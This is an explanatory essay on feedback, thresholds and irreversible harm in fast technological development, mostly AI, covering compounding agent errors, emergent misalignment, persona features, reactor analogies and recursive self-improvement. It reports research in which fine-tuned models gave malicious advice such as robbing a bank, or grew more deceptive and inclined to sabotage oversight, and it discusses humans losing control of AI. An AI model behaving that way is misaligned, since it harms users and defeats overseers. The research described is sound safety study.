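# Small Errors, Feedback and Irreversible Harm in Fast Technological Development

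## The argument and the ideas it rests on

One argument people have made for slowing or pausing several technologies with very large possible effects comes from the study of complex systems. In such a system, a small mistake can grow into a large one, gradual change can end in a sudden break, and some damage is permanent. If a new technology develops in this way, and quickly, its builders may have no chance to correct their mistakes. The argument is most familiar today from the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), but nuclear engineers, ecologists, atmospheric chemists and researchers of financial crises worked out most of its parts earlier, using cases with a longer record of errors and their results.

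Those who use the argument rarely write it out in full. As a list of premises it looks like this:

1. Fast technological development contains self-reinforcing feedback: progress brings more progress, and an error can bring more error.
2. The outcome depends on thresholds, and nobody knows where they lie.
3. The developers have overlooked some variable that matters.
4. Events move faster than people can detect an error and correct it.
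5. Some of the possible outcomes are beyond anyone's power to undo.
6. Lowering the chance of such an outcome is worth the benefits that delay gives up.

Therefore development should slow down or pause.

Mathematics can settle part of the premises about feedback and thresholds. A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its size grows exponentially, and in some simple equations a steady state disappears when one number passes a certain value. Only observation can support the claim that AI research, a reactor or a market follows such equations. The premises about overlooked variables, slow correction and permanent damage are entirely empirical. The one about overlooked variables is hard to test because nobody can name the variable in advance, so the best evidence is how often experts in comparable fields have missed something important. The last premise is a value judgement. A patient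 waiting for a drug that AI might help to find and someone mainly concerned with the survival of later generations can agree on every fact and still disagree about how much delay is acceptable.

The conclusion needs all six premises. Without feedback, a mistake tends to stay about the same size. If engineers knew where the threshold lay, they could stop short of it, and if they had overlooked nothing, they could rely on their own forecasts. If correction is faster than events, people can repair a growing error while it is still small. If everything can be repaired, making mistakes may even be the most efficient way to learn. And a person who values the benefits highly enough will knowingly accept the risk. Refuting one premise defeats only this argument. Other reasons for slowing a technology down, such as giving workers time to retrain, do not depend on it.

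None of the premises has to be certain. Suppose a reader thinks each of the five factual premises is 80 percent likely and treats them as independent. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. In practice they are hardly independent, because overlooking a variable makes detection slower. A one-in-three chance that the conditions for a catastrophe exist may be enough to act on if the loss would be vast and delay would do little harm, so the argument depends heavily on the value judgement. The conclusion also depends on the practical assumption that slower development would give people time to find the error and that they would use it.

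### The basic terms

The *state* of a system at a given moment is the set of facts that, together with the rules the system follows, determine what it does next. For a car coasting on a straight road, position and speed are nearly enough.

In a *linear* system, the effect is proportional to the cause. A driver who buys 1 percent more petrol pays 1 percent more. If y = ax, replacing x with 1.01x turns y into 1.01y, whatever the size of x. A *nonlinear* system lacks this proportion, so a small change can have a large effect or none. The departure can be mild, as with braking distance, which grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car going 1 percent faster needs about 2 percent more road to stop. It can also be drastic. An error of 1 percent in the height of a four-metre lorry is four centimetres. The lorry still fits under a bridge with ten centimetres of expected clearance, but it hits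 a bridge with only three and loses its roof. An engineer can test a linear system at small scale and multiply up the result, but with a nonlinear system, a long run of harmless small trials may be no guide to the next, larger one.

*Feedback* is a loop in which the effect of a change acts back on its cause. A thermostat supplies *corrective feedback* by turning the heating off when the room gets too warm. A microphone in front of its own loudspeaker supplies *self-reinforcing feedback*, because it picks up the amplified sound and sends it back to be amplified again. (Engineers call the two kinds negative and positive, but the terms don't indicate whether the results are welcome.) Self-reinforcing feedback does not always lead to continued growth. If each trip around the loop returns the sound at 90 percent of its previous strength, 35 percent is left after ten trips and the sound dies out.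 If each trip returns 110 percent, the sound reaches 259 percent of its original strength after ten trips and becomes a howl that grows until the amplifier reaches its limit.

A *threshold* is a value of some condition beyond which a system moves to a different state. A canoe that leans a little rights itself, but past a certain angle its own weight pulls it further over. At that point, self-reinforcing feedback has replaced corrective feedback. A beginner who has only ever leaned a little has not learned where that angle is. *Irreversibility* means that the system cannot return to its earlier state, and it comes in degrees. A canoeist who capsizes has to swim but can get the boat upright again, whereas a secret cannot be taken back once people know it. An irreversible change can also be desirable, as with the eradication of smallpox, which was meant to be permanent.

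### From Butler to the present argument

People worried about the speed of technological development before computers existed. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published a newspaper article called "Darwin among the Machines" in June 1863. By his own account, it was the first part he wrote of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a scholar persuades his country to destroy much of its machinery. The scholar fears how rapidly machines are turning into something else, rather than the machines already in use, and he wants people to check this change while they still can. The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of feedback in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and the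 result would be an "intelligence explosion". In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma: a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects and hardest to change once they do. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in systems whose parts act on one another too quickly for operators to step in (*Normal Accidents*, 1984). Writers on AI have since combined these ideas, and in 2026 some heads of AI companies were calling for a slower pace.

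Good drew nearly the opposite practical conclusion. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He said it would be the last invention people need make only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, but he treated this as a proviso and not as a reason to wait. The feedback premise on its own therefore does not favour caution. It also does not establish when the machine will be built. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

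### Halting, or correcting along the way

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the dangers of AI, want a worldwide halt to the race to build superhuman AI. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they retell the story of the first nuclear reactor. Enrico Fermi's team ran it in 1942 under the stands of a university sports ground, with almost none of the protection a modern inspector would demand. They argue that it did no harm because Fermi understood the chain reaction and had predicted its course. They then imagine people building the same pile of warm bricks without that understanding. One character objects that every self-reinforcing process eventually meets a limit, and that scientists cannot agree where the danger begins. The other replies that a limit need not be low, since a bullet's speed is limited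 too. He adds that disagreement about the threshold should make people more worried, because it means they do not yet know what they are doing, and he advises them to figure out the science first.

The reply about limits is right, but the reply about disagreement depends on a feature of the story that AI may not share. In the story, every available model of the bricks predicts an explosion, and people disagree only about where it is. AI researchers disagree about whether there is any such point, so a threshold could be just ahead or there could be none within reach. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood neutrons, which is a good reason both to be careful and to be less sure that the explosion is there.

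Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has stated the premise about slow correction more precisely. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* (2026), Gardels quotes him on two turning points. At the later one, AI systems become capable enough to achieve their objectives whatever people want. The danger begins at the earlier one, which is much harder to perceive, when the time left before that loss of control (L) becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the problem of control (C). Russell reports that most of the people he talks to believe this earlier point has already passed. That is opinion, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure C for a problem that nobody has solved. Still, if the danger depends on L and C, a slowdown must lengthen L by more than it lengthens C, and a halt that also stopped the research on control might fail to do so.

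A halt is only the strictest of the policies the premises could support. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, where people learn about a technology by scaling it up, from learning by waiting, where knowledge arrives with time. In their model a developer can raise the scale of the technology but never lower it. Going slowly therefore keeps open the choice of stopping if bad news arrives, but it means forgoing benefits if the news is good. A complete stop would also give up whatever people learn by building. They recommend a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period, adjusted as information comes in.

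The opposite camp holds that society will have time to correct its mistakes without any such cap. The fullest statement of this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish four stages, which are the invention of AI methods, the building of products, adoption, and the slow spread of use through an economy, and they find limits on the speed of each. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the whole building around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but so lightly that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, though that figure is now two years old. Their most telling example compares two feedback loops. The program AlphaZero learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself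 for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That process took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that experts overlook things. They describe a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) treats unpredictable social effects as a hallmark of powerful technologies. They note that the harm some people have suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the manipulation of elections by AI, which many had forecast, had not materialised. Because they consider such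 forecasts unreliable, they prefer *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to restrictions aimed at a particular predicted harm.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also written for the Knight Institute, argues for resilience. When self-spreading programs began to cause billions of dollars of damage on the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at repairing it. Restricting AI models might gain only a few months, because freely available models follow close behind the best ones, and enforcing the restrictions for longer would require ever wider government control over research. The paper concedes, however, that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology.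 The internet example is also limited because the network survived. Recovery works as a policy only if the first failure leaves something to recover, and the premise about irreversible outcomes is that the worst failures would not.

Feedback inside the laboratory is the other weak point, as Narayanan acknowledges. In a keynote lecture of July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the slow view "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He does not expect a sudden discontinuity. AI systems do best at tasks whose results are easy to check, so self-improvement might make them much faster and cheaper without making them as creative as human researchers. Many bottlenecks also lie outside the laboratory. Testing a new medical treatment, for example, can take thousands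 of patients and 10 to 15 years. These bottlenecks are a strong reason to expect the benefits to come slowly, but a weaker reason to expect the same of the harms, since an attack on a computer network does not require this kind of testing.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects both the slow diffusion and the strict speed limits in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, also warned in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that full recursive self-improvement, in which systems can build their own successors entirely, might increase the risk of humans losing control. If humans lost control at that stage, the slow steps of adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would come too late to help.

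## How small errors grow, and when they stay small

The best-known example of a small error growing into a large one comes from weather forecasting. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reduced the circulation of a fluid warmed from below to three equations with no random terms and solved them by computer. For about 1,650 steps the circulation oscillated regularly, with slowly widening swings, and then it began to switch direction at intervals with no visible pattern. Lorenz showed that such irregular motion is ordinarily unstable. Two states that differ by too little to measure eventually become very different, so nobody can forecast the distant future in detail without perfect observations. This property is called *sensitivity to initial conditions* and is the mark of chaos. Science News' *Born half a century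 ago, chaos theory languished for years* points out that Lorenz did not use the word "chaos".

While the gap between two nearly identical states is still small, it grows exponentially on average:

d(t) = d(0) × exp(Lt)

Here d(0) is the initial error, d(t) is the error after time t, and L is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which the error multiplies. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some size D, which takes a time of ln(D/d(0))/L. Instruments that are a thousand times better divide d(0) by 1,000 and so extend the forecast by ln(1000)/L, or about 6.9/L. If errors doubled every two days, L would be about 0.35 per day and the gain would be about twenty days. Each further thousandfold improvement would add only another twenty. Halving L would double the length of the forecast, so slowing a chaotic process extends the forecast in proportion, provided the slowdown acts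 on whatever multiplies the errors.

The *logistic map*, a rule that ecologists have used as a crude model of an animal population, shows the effect with nothing more than a pocket calculator. It turns a number x between 0 and 1 into the next number, r × x × (1 − x). With r = 4, the error doubles on average at every step, so L is ln 2, or about 0.69. Here are two sequences whose starting values differ by one millionth:

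| Step | Start at 0.300000 | Start at 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0879 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.1770 | 0.1505 | 0.026 |
| 18 | 0.1061 | 0.0021 | 0.104 |
| 20 | 0.9418 | 0.0331 | 0.909 |

The two sequences are almost indistinguishable for the first ten steps, but by step 20 one is near the top of the range and the other near the bottom. Starting values that differed by a billionth would stay close for only about ten steps longer, since ln(1000)/0.69 is about ten.

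However, neither sequence ever leaves the range from 0 to 1, so the gap cannot grow beyond 1. The long-run pattern is also predictable. From almost any starting value, the sequence spends about a fifth of its steps below 0.1. The motion of Lorenz's fluid is bounded too, because once it becomes strong enough, friction and heat loss remove energy faster than the heating supplies it. Lorenz noted that the statistics of turbulent flow often behave regularly even when its details do not. This is why the climate is much more predictable than the weather. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

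A nonlinear rule does not always magnify errors, either. With r = 2, the logistic map takes both starting values to within a millionth of 0.5 in four steps, and the initial difference disappears. Whether errors grow or die out depends on r, so anyone who claims that AI development is chaotic has to show what corresponds to r and how large it is. Even then, unpredictability alone would not imply catastrophe. For a catastrophe, either some state within the system's normal range must be disastrous, or something, such as runaway growth, must push the system out of that range. Forecasters can also limit errors without perfect instruments by measuring the weather again every day and starting a new forecast, which removes much of the error before it grows.

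### When mistakes add up over many steps

A long task can fail even if no error grows. If it has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole task, the chance of success is p to the power n. At 99 percent per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds only about 37 percent of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For an even chance, this gives about 69 steps at 99 percent and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. When reliability is already this high, an improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show in a test of single steps, allows a task to be ten times as long with the same chance of success.

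All of this assumes that nobody repairs mistakes. If a checker repairs nine out of ten errors in time to prevent harm, the failure rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. But if the checker also turns 2 percent of correct steps into wrong ones, only 97.9 percent of steps come out right, and the chance of finishing drops to 12 percent, compared with 37 percent without a checker. With these error and repair rates, the checker helps only if it spoils fewer than one correct step in 110.

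*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the need for human judgement in autonomous AI systems, reports that asking language models to reconsider their answers can make them change correct answers to wrong ones. Whether self-correction helps depends on where the feedback comes from and how the model was trained. For example, seeing that a program failed to run gives a model new information that a request to think again lacks. The paper therefore recommends that testers count how many correct answers a model makes wrong as well as how many wrong answers it corrects.

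### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

METR, a research organisation, tests AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that a constant *hazard rate* could explain METR's results. The hazard rate is the chance of failure per unit of time, given that the agent has not failed yet. If it is constant, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, but measured in the time a person would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks.

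This predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, should be 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in early 2025, METR first found an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that METR's March 2026 figures for the same model were about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The predicted ratio lies between the two, so it is roughly right, but the measurements are too rough to support a more exact conclusion.

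Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which must go right, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed less than half a percent of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. They may have been better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord pointed out that the same pattern would appear if the group contained people of different ability.

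*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) revises its author's earlier view of AI agents. It accepts a newer analysis that uses a Weibull curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t without failing is exp(−(t/λ)^k). λ sets the overall timescale, and k is 1 if the hazard rate is constant, below 1 if it falls during the task and above 1 if it rises. The fitted value of k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On this reading, an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second, whereas the argument about growing errors would suggest the opposite.

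*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves cannot support this conclusion, because tasks that take people equally long may not be equally hard for an agent. For example, an agent might have a constant half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks and of a thousand minutes on the other half. It would complete 75 percent of the ten-minute tasks and 47 percent of the 100-minute tasks, nearly all of the latter from the easier half. If it had a single constant failure rate and completed 75 percent of the ten-minute tasks, it would complete only about 5 percent of the 100-minute tasks. Someone who fitted one curve to all the tasks would therefore wrongly conclude that the agent became more reliable as it worked.

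Zhao avoids this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. At a constant hazard rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the rate rises during the task, failure is more likely in the second hour than in the first, so two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a task shorter than two hours. In METR's public data, no model's failure rate clearly fell. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, it appeared to rise. The results from the newer release are less consistent. When Zhao separates tasks with measured human times from those with estimated times, no leading model shows a clear rise in either group.

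These results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, for instance that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty increased steadily outside that range. An apparent rise in the failure rate could therefore mean that errors are building up, or that longer tasks are harder for AI than the human times suggest. Zhao's evidence is enough to reject any confident claim that agents become safer as they work, but not to show that they become less safe. It also cannot settle the question for the newest models, because METR's tasks are now too easy for them.

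### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues avoided uneven difficulty by inventing a task whose length they could control. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But the best model in the initial tests, which had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If it had been 99 percent accurate at every turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69.

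To test whether the models were simply struggling with the growing length of the conversation, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen number of wrong answers. When the record was entirely correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors it contained, the more often they got that turn wrong. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes includes more mistakes. This is self-reinforcing feedback on a small scale, and making the models larger did not remove it.

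The effect was easy to prevent. "Thinking" models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when the earlier answers were right. Deleting the earlier turns helped ordinary models, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. In a related test, the researchers asked models to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while large models that had to answer without first working through the problem in writing could not do more than six.

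These models all date from 2025, and adding numbers is far simpler than most real work. The researchers also observed self-conditioning in more realistic tests, such as shopping on a simulated website, so it is not just a product of the dictionary task. Whether a mistake can be undone depends on where it ends up. Deleting the conversation removes a wrong sum but does not restore a file that an agent has deleted from someone's computer.

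### Narrow training with broad effects

Errors can also enter a model during training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* finished language models, meaning they trained them a little further on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the models gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the examples presented it as educational. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the flawed code, as well as on the code itself.

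In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and mathematics. When a user needed money quickly, a copy of GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice, which is worrying because people are more likely to overlook subtle errors. The effect also occurred with reinforcement learning, in which the model saw no wrong examples and only received higher scores for wrong answers.

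Whether this counts as a small error is debatable. Six thousand examples are very few compared with the text a model first learns from, and they cover a single subject, but all of them were wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed in correct examples, the effect depended on the proportion of wrong ones. Training on text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly malicious, although they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A few bad examples that enter a large collection by accident may therefore do little damage. The experiments are better evidence that narrow training can have surprising effects than that any small error will spread.

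The team also looked for the cause inside the model. Using a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a neural network's activity into features that people can often interpret, they compared the features before and after the harmful training. Out of 2.1 million, they picked out ten with particularly strong control over the misalignment. The most powerful corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the behaviour in the misaligned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single one made up to 62 percent of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, and weakening it brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these features,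 they found recurring stories about villains and domination. It seems that the models had already learned to imitate such characters and the wrong examples only made that imitation more likely, which would explain why so little training can have such a large effect.

Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to be careful with such results. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and more risky advice could misalign the recovered model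 again. They also found that abrupt changes in the model's internal numbers, which earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently accompany the change in behaviour.

Rao and colleagues did not rerun OpenAI's experiment, so the quick recovery seen there may still be genuine. But their result means that a developer should not consider a model cured just because it passes one test after a short repair. Someone also has to notice the problem before it can be repaired. The toxic persona feature may help, since in some of Wang and colleagues' experiments it signalled misalignment before the model's answers did.

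### Predicting when good output turns bad

A model's output can also change from good to bad within a single conversation, without any further training. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, propose a formula for when this happens. It is based on *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much weight each earlier piece of text has in producing the next one. The model represents each piece as a vector, or list of numbers. Multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives their dot product, which measures how strongly one piece favours the other. If B stands for typical good content and D for typical bad content, the number of good pieces the model produces before it turns is

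n* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/T) ÷ [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number. The sum covers every piece Pᵢ of the conversation so far, and T is a constant that depends on the design of the model. The part before the division sign measures how far the conversation favours good output over bad. If it is negative and the divisor is positive, the output is bad from the start. The divisor measures how much each new piece of good output adds to the pull of the bad. If good output mainly favours more good output, the divisor is negative and the model can go on producing good output indefinitely.

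Johnson and Huo illustrate this with B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5), T = 1 and a conversation of four pieces, A, C, C and A, where A = (0.4, −0.3). If C is (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, the formula gives 0.14, and the output turns bad after one good piece. If C is (−0.2, −0.2), the formula gives 3.3, and the model produces four good pieces first. What people put into the conversation can therefore hasten or delay the change.

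They tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, including versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. These models are small enough to run on an ordinary phone, and each has less than a thousandth as many parameters as the largest models Sinha and colleagues tested. The formula was right in 16 of 18 combinations of model and question. However, most of the outputs were bad from the start, so a rule that always predicted an immediate turn would have been right in 13, only three fewer than the formula. Both of the formula's failures involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which contains the words of the false claim but states the opposite.

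The evidence for larger models is indirect. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent risky questions to ChatGPT and found harmful content in 53 percent of 1,200 answers. Johnson and Huo think the pattern of these answers is consistent with their formula, but they could not look inside ChatGPT to calculate n* and compare it with the actual answers.

Within a conversation, a turn toward bad output tends to last, because each bad output makes the next more likely. But it doesn't change the model itself, and a new conversation starts without the accumulated text. Safety training can also change the model's representations so that good output sustains itself, although Johnson and Huo expect that an unfamiliar topic or a hostile prompt could bring the problem back.

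## Self-reinforcing growth, from the nuclear reactor to AI research

Like an error, a technology can reinforce its own growth if each improvement helps people make the next one. This kind of growth is easiest to follow in a nuclear reactor, where it depends on a single number.

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and two or three neutrons. Some of the neutrons escape or are absorbed by other materials, and the rest split more nuclei. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of new fissions that follow from each fission. If k is 0.99, 1,000 fissions lead to 990 in the next generation and about 370 after 100 generations. If k is 1.01, the same 1,000 grow to about 2,700 after 100 generations. A reactor with a k of exactly 1 is *critical*, which means only that the reaction continues at a steady rate. Enlarging the reactor raises k because a smaller share of the neutrons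 escapes through the surface. Pulling out control rods, which absorb neutrons, also raises k.

Human operators can keep up with the reaction in a graphite pile because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons are released late. Most neutrons cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second, but the late ones come from unstable fragments of earlier fissions, which take about 13 seconds on average to release them. This raises the average time between generations to 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.086 seconds. When k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is slightly above 1, the reaction doubles after roughly ln(2)/(k − 1) generations. At a k of 1.0006, that is 1,155 generations, which take more than a minute and a half with the late neutrons and would take just over a second without them.

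The late neutrons slow the reaction only while the reaction depends on them. Once k passes about 1.0065, the neutrons released immediately can sustain the growth on their own, and the pile is *prompt critical*. At a k of 1.01, the reaction doubles about five times a second.

### Fermi's margin of safety

The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how Fermi kept within this margin. Chicago Pile-1 held about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide among 330 tonnes of graphite. On 2 December 1942, Fermi ordered his team to pull a control rod out another twelve inches. The rod was a wooden plank with a sheet of cadmium nailed to it. He announced that this time the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, before Fermi shut the pile down. The pile's k had reached about 1.0006, less than a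 tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical.

Yudkowsky and Soares stress how narrow the margin was. A pile with a k below 1 is useless as a source of power, and they write that it explodes when k is 0.65 percent above 1. They admit that even Fermi, who knew about the late neutrons beforehand, could have been wrong. If some unknown effect had appeared as the reaction grew and pushed k up to 1.02 before anyone could throw in emergency cadmium, Chicago would now have an exclusion zone. Bomb designers did encounter a surprise of this kind in the 1954 Castle Bravo test.

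A reactor can become prompt critical without exploding if its design includes corrective feedback that acts as fast as the chain reaction grows. Operators of TRIGA research reactors make them prompt critical on purpose for a fraction of a second, because the hot fuel immediately lowers k and ends the burst.

The pile's builders also had more warning than the story suggests. Uranium always releases a few neutrons by itself, and a pile with a k below 1 multiplies them by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Fermi's team measured the neutrons as the pile grew and could use this formula to work out, while still safely below the threshold, at which layer the pile would become critical. Without the formula, the same readings would have shown only that the number of neutrons was gradually rising.

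AI developers have no such formula for calculating from today's models how far they are from a system that improves itself without help, and in this respect the lesson of the pile carries over. The narrow margin does not, because the figure of 0.65 percent comes from the physics of uranium. A reactor also produces useful power only once it is critical, whereas AI systems have been useful to researchers for some time while people still direct the work. There is therefore a considerable range between an AI that helps with research and one that does all of it, though nobody knows how much of that range remains.

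Late neutrons are a better comparison for the slow steps in AI research. Suppose AI systems can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but a person still has to decide which experiment to run, and a large training run still takes weeks. These slow steps limit the speed of the whole loop, however fast the others become. If AI systems could complete the loop without people, human decisions would no longer slow it, much as a prompt critical reactor can sustain its chain reaction without waiting for late neutrons. The share of late neutrons is set by physics, but a company can remove its human steps one at a time and has a commercial reason to do so.

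### How fast a research loop can grow

The closest equivalent of k for AI research is the return on research effort, usually written r (unrelated to the r of the logistic map). It is the number of times the capability of AI software doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. If good ideas become harder to find, r is low.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and twice as capable a system does twice as much research per month. To double the capability of the software, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before, but the researchers now work twice as fast. The time it takes changes by a factor of

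2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, and at r = 0.7 it takes 35 percent more. If the first doubling takes six months, the next nine go like this:

| Assumption | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| r = 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| r = 0.7 | 20 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |
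| r = 1.2, with a fixed number of chips | 15 months | 4 years | 17 years |

Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand. Below r = 1, capability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last, whereas a reactor's chain reaction dies out below k = 1. Above r = 1, each doubling in AI research would take less time than the last, unlike in a reactor with a constant k. At r = 1.2, the formula predicts infinite capability after about four and a half years, so something else must slow the growth before then. The formula does not show whether that slowdown would come while capability was still at a harmless level.

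One obvious candidate is the supply of computer chips. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, so a thousand new AI researchers who share the same chips cannot run a thousand times as many experiments. The last row of the table shows the case where the number of chips is fixed and research effort is assumed to rise only with the square root of capability. The factor then becomes 2^(1/r − 1/2), and at r = 1.2 each doubling takes 26 percent longer than the one before. In this case, the loop would accelerate only if r were above 2. A company can loosen the limit by buying more chips, but then the pace also depends on money, factories and electricity.

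The argument therefore depends on estimating r from total past research effort and the progress it brought. Both are hard to measure, and people can reasonably disagree about them. If the true value of r is near 1, a modest error in either measurement would be enough to change the forecast from an explosion to a gradual slowdown, or the reverse.

Forecasters therefore disagree very widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article from 2025, describes a scenario studied by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit. He thinks perhaps only a few dozen people produce the biggest innovations in AI, whereas a company with AI researchers of that quality could run thousands or millions of copies. His estimates include a possible thousandfold leap in capability within a year. At r = 1.2, and with no shortage of chips, the first doubling would have to take less than two months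 for this to happen. Other research, based on interviews with people in the field, suggested that the pace might rise two- to 20-fold.

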